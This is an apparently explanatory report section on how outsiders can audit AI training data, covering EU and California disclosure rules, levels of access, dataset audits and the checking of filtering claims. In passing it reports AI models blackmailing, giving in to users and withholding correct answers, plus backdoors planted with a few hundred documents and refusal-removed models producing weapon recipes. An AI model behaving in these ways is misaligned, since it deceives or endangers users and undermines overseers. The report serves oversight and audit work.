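An open corpus is also a fixed copy, so it still contains a planted page even if the page later changes or the attacker deletes it. Once someone discovers a trigger, anyone can search successive versions of the corpus for it to see when the planted documents arrived and whether the developer has removed them. Searching other open corpora would show which of them contain the documents.

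For traits inherited from a teacher model, an auditor can also have a different model answer the same prompts and train a new student on its answers. But the auditor still has to know which trait or trigger to test for. The corpus doesn't list these, so the auditor has to find them by testing the model itself.

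## What disclosure law gives auditors, and what they would need

Developers who offer AI models in the European Union or California must publicly describe their training data but don't have to publish it. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, and California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary". Both laws mainly serve copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the corpus. Safety auditors need different information, little of which is in the summaries.

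### What the European summary contains

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form that developers fill in. Every general-purpose model on the EU market, including free and open-source models, must have a summary that covers all stages of training.

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
| --- | --- |
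| All text together | One of three sizes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Web pages the developer collected | Names of the crawlers, dates, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
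| Data from users | Whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| Text written by AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |
| Illegal content | A general description of the measures for removing it |

These categories are coarse. The middle size range spans a factor of 10,000, so it would include both a Deep Ignorance model and Olmo 3. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type. For a model trained on 6 trillion tokens of public text, that is 180 billion tokens. The hazard-related biology papers in the Deep Ignorance experiments totaled roughly 150 million tokens, so a developer could use a collection a thousand times that size without naming it. The developer also doesn't have to disclose the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

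The form's biggest gap for a safety auditor is its coverage of filtering. The section on removing data covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as child sexual abuse material and terrorist content. Published virology papers are legal, so a developer that removed every hazardous biology paper could fill in the form identically to one that removed none.

The obligation has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has been able to enforce the obligation since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office may check whether a developer filled in the form correctly, but under the notice it does not check whether specific content was in the training data.

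### The summaries so far

In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only four public summaries of training content and one similar document from Microsoft (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They graded the five documents on 242 points, and Apertus scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's answer to whether public data had been used was that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

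Most large developers have since published something. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker from the same research group in Dublin, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. These are some of its grades:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baguettotron and Monad (Pleias) | A+ | A+ |
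| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D | F |

The grades measure how well a developer filled in the form, not how much an outsider learns from it. Bria AI, which makes image generators, got an A for usefulness in the January assessment even though it trains only on licensed data and the form requires almost no information about such data. The graders also cannot check whether the answers are true.

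The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) describes what the summaries lacked in August. Most developers said they used Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but not which of its dated versions, so nobody could tell which pages the developers had available. No developer had listed the domains it crawled, although the form requires this. Some answers were too vague to be proven false, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content.

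### California's version

AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) lists twelve categories of information that a developer must disclose, including the types of data, how the developer acquired them, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. xAI argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court in California denied its challenge in March 2026, and the company is appealing.

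Developers must say whether they cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the data, and why. This category is closer to what a safety auditor wants than anything in the European form. A filter for hazardous biology would seem to belong there, even though the text it removes is legal. But a high-level summary can cover the filter in a sentence, and the early disclosures are very general. OpenAI's would be true of almost any large model. According to Orr, it lists publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data.

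Orr doubts that more detail of the same kind would help much. He argues that accountability depends on why developers included the data they did, and that knowing what a dataset contains reveals little about this. He is probably right about questions of responsibility. But an auditor who wants to know which text a model learned a capability from can work from the contents alone, provided they are complete.

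### What an auditor can do with a summary

Auditors can't use any of the tracing methods described so far with only a summary, because it doesn't contain the training text they would need to search, score, map or remove. A summary can still give them two useful leads.

An auditor can download the public datasets listed in a developer's disclosure and use them as a proxy corpus, as Vetter and colleagues did with Dolma 3. These datasets would be a better proxy than an arbitrary web corpus because the developer has confirmed using at least part of them. They would still be only a proxy, since the developer may have filtered the data.

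The names of the models that wrote synthetic data may be more useful, because an auditor could test those models for traits they may have passed on, such as Gemini's tendency to blackmail. However, developers do not have to disclose how they used each model's answers. Olmo 3 learned to give in to users from the contrast between two Qwen models' answers, which a list naming both models would not reveal.

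### Five levels of access

| What the auditor has | What the auditor can establish | What stays unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A summary | Which large public datasets and which teacher models the developer says it used | Whether any particular document was in the training data |
| A search interface | Whether a known text is in the corpus, and how many times | Paraphrases, and anything the auditor doesn't think to search for |
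| The full corpus | How much text of each kind there is and what a filter missed; with the model's weights, also which documents have high influence scores | Whether removing those documents would change the model |
| The corpus and checkpoints | At which stage a capability or behaviour appeared | Which of that stage's documents caused it |
| The corpus, checkpoints and means to retrain | How the model changes when a group of documents is missing | The effect of most single documents, which is too small to measure |

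The means to retrain a model include the training code, the order of the data and enough processors. Olmo 3 provides everything except the processors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are in the first row.

Checkpoints are probably the most useful thing a regulator could request from a reluctant developer. Testing them can rule out nearly all the training data as the source of a capability, as it did for disinformation in OLMo 2, even if the auditor never sees the corpus. The developer could then search the data from the relevant training stage, although the auditor would have to trust the result.

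### Two audits of public datasets

LAION-5B was a public list of 5.85 billion links to web images with their captions, and developers used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it linked to child sexual abuse material. He compared the images' digital fingerprints with those of known abuse images held by child-protection organisations and identified 3,226 suspected entries. Outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them.

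LAION, the German non-profit behind the dataset, took it offline. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed 2,236 links, about one in 2.6 million, with the help of child-protection groups. An auditor who checked a random sample, or who had no access to the fingerprints, would almost certainly have missed them all.

LAION could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded, or the models trained on them. Casper and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably stop people from using existing copies of an open model, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for creating synthetic abuse material. The audit also does not show that those models got this ability from the illegal images. An image generator can combine things it learned from separate, legal pictures, so a model trained on the cleaned list might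 also be able to create such material.

The second audit covered far more data. *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets* (Ayrey, 2026) describes how the security company Truffle Security searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models and data. The company found 221,303 working passwords, keys and other credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects and 318 tokens that would let a stranger alter software packages on Docker Hub.

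One key to an Amazon account connected with a Brazilian lender ended up in open training data because someone had pasted code containing it into a chatbot. The conversation became part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the dataset in which Goodfire's researchers noticed OLMo 2's harmful compliance. Other datasets had copied the conversation about 18 times, so deleting it from LMSYS-Chat-1M would have left those copies in place.

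The owner of a leaked credential can revoke it, which makes every copy useless, including any that a model has memorised. Most other harmful data has no such remedy. But revocation can't undo anything an intruder did earlier, and one of the credentials Truffle Security found gave access to personal data on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. Truffle Security told Hugging Face about the findings before publishing them, and Hugging Face's chief technology officer helped extend the scanning software to the site's storage buckets.

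If an audit found hazardous biology in a corpus, the developer could remove it from future versions, but nobody could revoke the information, and copies of the corpus and of the models trained on it would remain in use. Both audits also searched for things that a program can identify, by matching an image's fingerprint or testing whether a key works. Hazardous knowledge can be worded in many ways, which is why the Deep Ignorance filter needed thousands of terms and still removed so much harmless text.

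### What Apertus 1.5 documents

Apertus 1.5 shows how much a developer can disclose voluntarily. The *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* by Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) links to a list of all the training datasets, which anyone can download, with their versions and licences. The team excluded material with non-commercial or research-only licences. It also applied website owners' opt-outs retroactively, dropping copies of pages made before the owner blocked crawlers.

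The report also describes gaps in these checks. Some image datasets record only where an image is hosted, not the page it appeared on, so the team could not apply the opt-outs to them. For images and audio, the team mostly relied on the publishers' own filtering and did not scan comprehensively for sexual or violent content. Given what was found in LAION-5B, scanning for such content is an obvious place for an outside audit to start, and the open list makes such an audit possible.

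Even a conscientious developer can lose track of its data. The first attempt to train the 8-billion-parameter model silently left out the high-quality English web text, mathematics and code, because the files were spread across personal folders with no single inventory. The team discarded that run and restarted. Later, automatic deletion rules erased parts of the processed corpus, which the team regenerated from its scripts. An auditor should therefore ask for records of what the training program read, since a list of intended sources can be wrong even when the developer is honest.

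The team wrote safety-test prompts about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons in five languages. It tested both the release candidates and versions with their refusals removed, which distinguishes what a model can produce from what it refuses to produce. With refusals removed, the models produced realistic-looking recipes. The testers judged that none of the recipes they examined was sufficient for assembly at home or added to what is on the web. The models refused less often in Serbian, the low-resource language in the test.

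We can learn little about biology from these results. The team left out the production of biological weapons because it assumed an attacker working at home. The final models score 53.4% and 56.9% on the full WMDP test, which also covers chemistry and cybersecurity. Both scores are well above chance, but skill at multiple-choice tests may explain part of that. The team gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against biological weapons, but the results in the weapons section are the team's own.

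No one has yet connected these tests to the data. The filters described in the report remove personal information and toxic language, but not hazardous science. Because the corpus is open, outsiders could apply the Deep Ignorance filter to it and count the documents it flags.

### Why outsiders can't check a filtering claim

Several developers of closed or open-weight models say they removed hazardous material before training. OpenAI said it removed hazardous biology data for gpt-oss, and Moonshot said it removed hacking data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outsiders can check these claims only by testing the finished model, and the results have too many possible explanations to show whether the material was removed.

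A low score on hazardous questions may mean that the developer filtered the corpus or used unlearning, or that the model has learned to withhold correct answers. A high score may come from a poor filter, from harmless text that teaches the same thing, or from skill at multiple-choice tests. To measure a filter's effect, the auditor would need a second model trained without the filter. Moonshot trained such a model and published its score, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

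Open weights help auditors a little. An auditor could train gpt-oss or Kimi further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as Deep Ignorance did to distinguish unlearning from filtering. If the model quickly recovered the dangerous knowledge, that would show the knowledge had been in it all along. Auditors can't run this test on models such as Claude, whose weights are secret. Even with open weights, the test doesn't show which documents the developer removed.

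Developers could make their claims much easier to assess without publishing any hazardous text. They could report the share of documents removed at each stage, the share of known hazardous documents that the filter missed in a labelled test, and scores for small models trained on filtered and unfiltered data. Deep Ignorance (O'Brien et al.) reports all of this. Outsiders would still have to take a closed developer's figures on trust, but figures are easier to contradict later than a claim of "appropriate measures".

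### The case against publishing everything

Publishing a corpus also publishes any hazardous text in it. Most of this text came from public web pages and papers, which limits how much a release adds, but the corpus still makes the text easier to obtain. A corpus is cleaned and in one place, it keeps pages that their owners have since deleted, and anyone can run a classifier over it to extract the worst 1%. For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues withheld the text their filter had removed.

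Publishing training data is less dangerous when the developer has filtered it well, because the published corpus would not include the removed text. The developer could keep that text private and publish the rest. Outsiders could then look for hazardous documents that the filter missed, but not for harmless ones it removed. Developers who trained on unfiltered data would have the most to withhold.

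Matlin and colleagues warn that a map of influential text made for a safety audit could also guide targeted poisoning or help someone concentrate harmful skills in a model. An attacker who knew that a small category of web page had an unusually strong effect on some ability would know where to plant documents. A scored list of hazardous biology text would be worse, since it would show people what to study. However, Souly and colleagues planted backdoors with 250 documents and no map, and anyone with enough processors can compute a map from an open corpus. Withholding document scores, as Matlin and colleagues plan to do, makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it.

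Privacy and copyright concerns can both limit what auditors can see. A fixed public copy of a corpus preserves evidence for auditors, but it also preserves leaked keys and personal pages that people wanted deleted. Retroactive opt-outs, as in Apertus, respect the owners' wishes, but later versions of the corpus then no longer match what an older model was trained on. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits also give developers a reason to disclose as little as possible. Openly licensed corpora such as the Common Pile avoid much of the copyright problem.

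Some researchers want to restrict the most dangerous biological data before it reaches any corpus. In February 2026 a group proposed in *Science* that biological data be graded by "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Most of the data would stay open, with access controls on the small part that could most help a model design or improve a pathogen. The proposal mainly covers new experimental data for specialised biology models, rather than the papers and web pages that language models are trained on.

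One objection is that vaccine developers and disease trackers need the same data quickly, and a slow approval process could lead to deaths. Restricting only a narrow part of the data would partly address this. The controls seem less able to deal with results that are already published. For those, the developer's own filter remains the main safeguard, so someone has to be able to check it.

### Confidential inspection

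A government institute could examine the corpus in private, using questions and lists too sensitive to publish. This would not make the hazardous or copyrighted text any easier to find. The LAION-5B audit worked partly this way, since child-protection organisations confirmed the matches without releasing the images or their fingerprints.

The EU has some of the necessary powers. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on August 24, 2026, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under another part of Article 53, developers must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, including how they obtained, selected and filtered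 their data. This goes well beyond the public summary, and it is where a question about biology filters would belong. (Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.)

But documentation is still the developer's own account. The Act's provision on evaluations mentions access to the model and source code, but not to the training text. Cooperation so far has also centred on models, as in the case reported in IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A regulator might argue that it can request a corpus as additional information, but no public case has tested this.

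The institute could inspect the corpus without moving it. It could send its searches and classifiers to the developer, run them on the developer's machines under supervision, and take away only counts and a few documents to read. For the most important questions, the developer could repeat the end of training from a saved checkpoint with some documents removed. This would take far less compute than a complete run, and the developer already has the processors.

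The institute would also have to check that it had the right corpus, since a developer could hand over a copy with the relevant documents removed. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a defence in which the developer records its data, code and checkpoints during training, and the verifier later repeats a few randomly chosen segments of the run. If training on the stated data doesn't lead from one checkpoint to the next, the record is false. Even this could miss a few hundred undisclosed documents, because they would affect only a few segments.

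Secrecy makes errors harder to catch. Researchers found several of the weaknesses described in earlier sections, such as influence scores that don't match the results of retraining, by repeating one another's work on public models and data. Outside researchers couldn't repeat an institute's confidential work, so a regulator who relied on its finding would be trusting one team's choice of method. The institute could reduce this problem by first testing its methods on an open model such as Olmo 3 and publishing the results, including how often the methods picked out the wrong documents.
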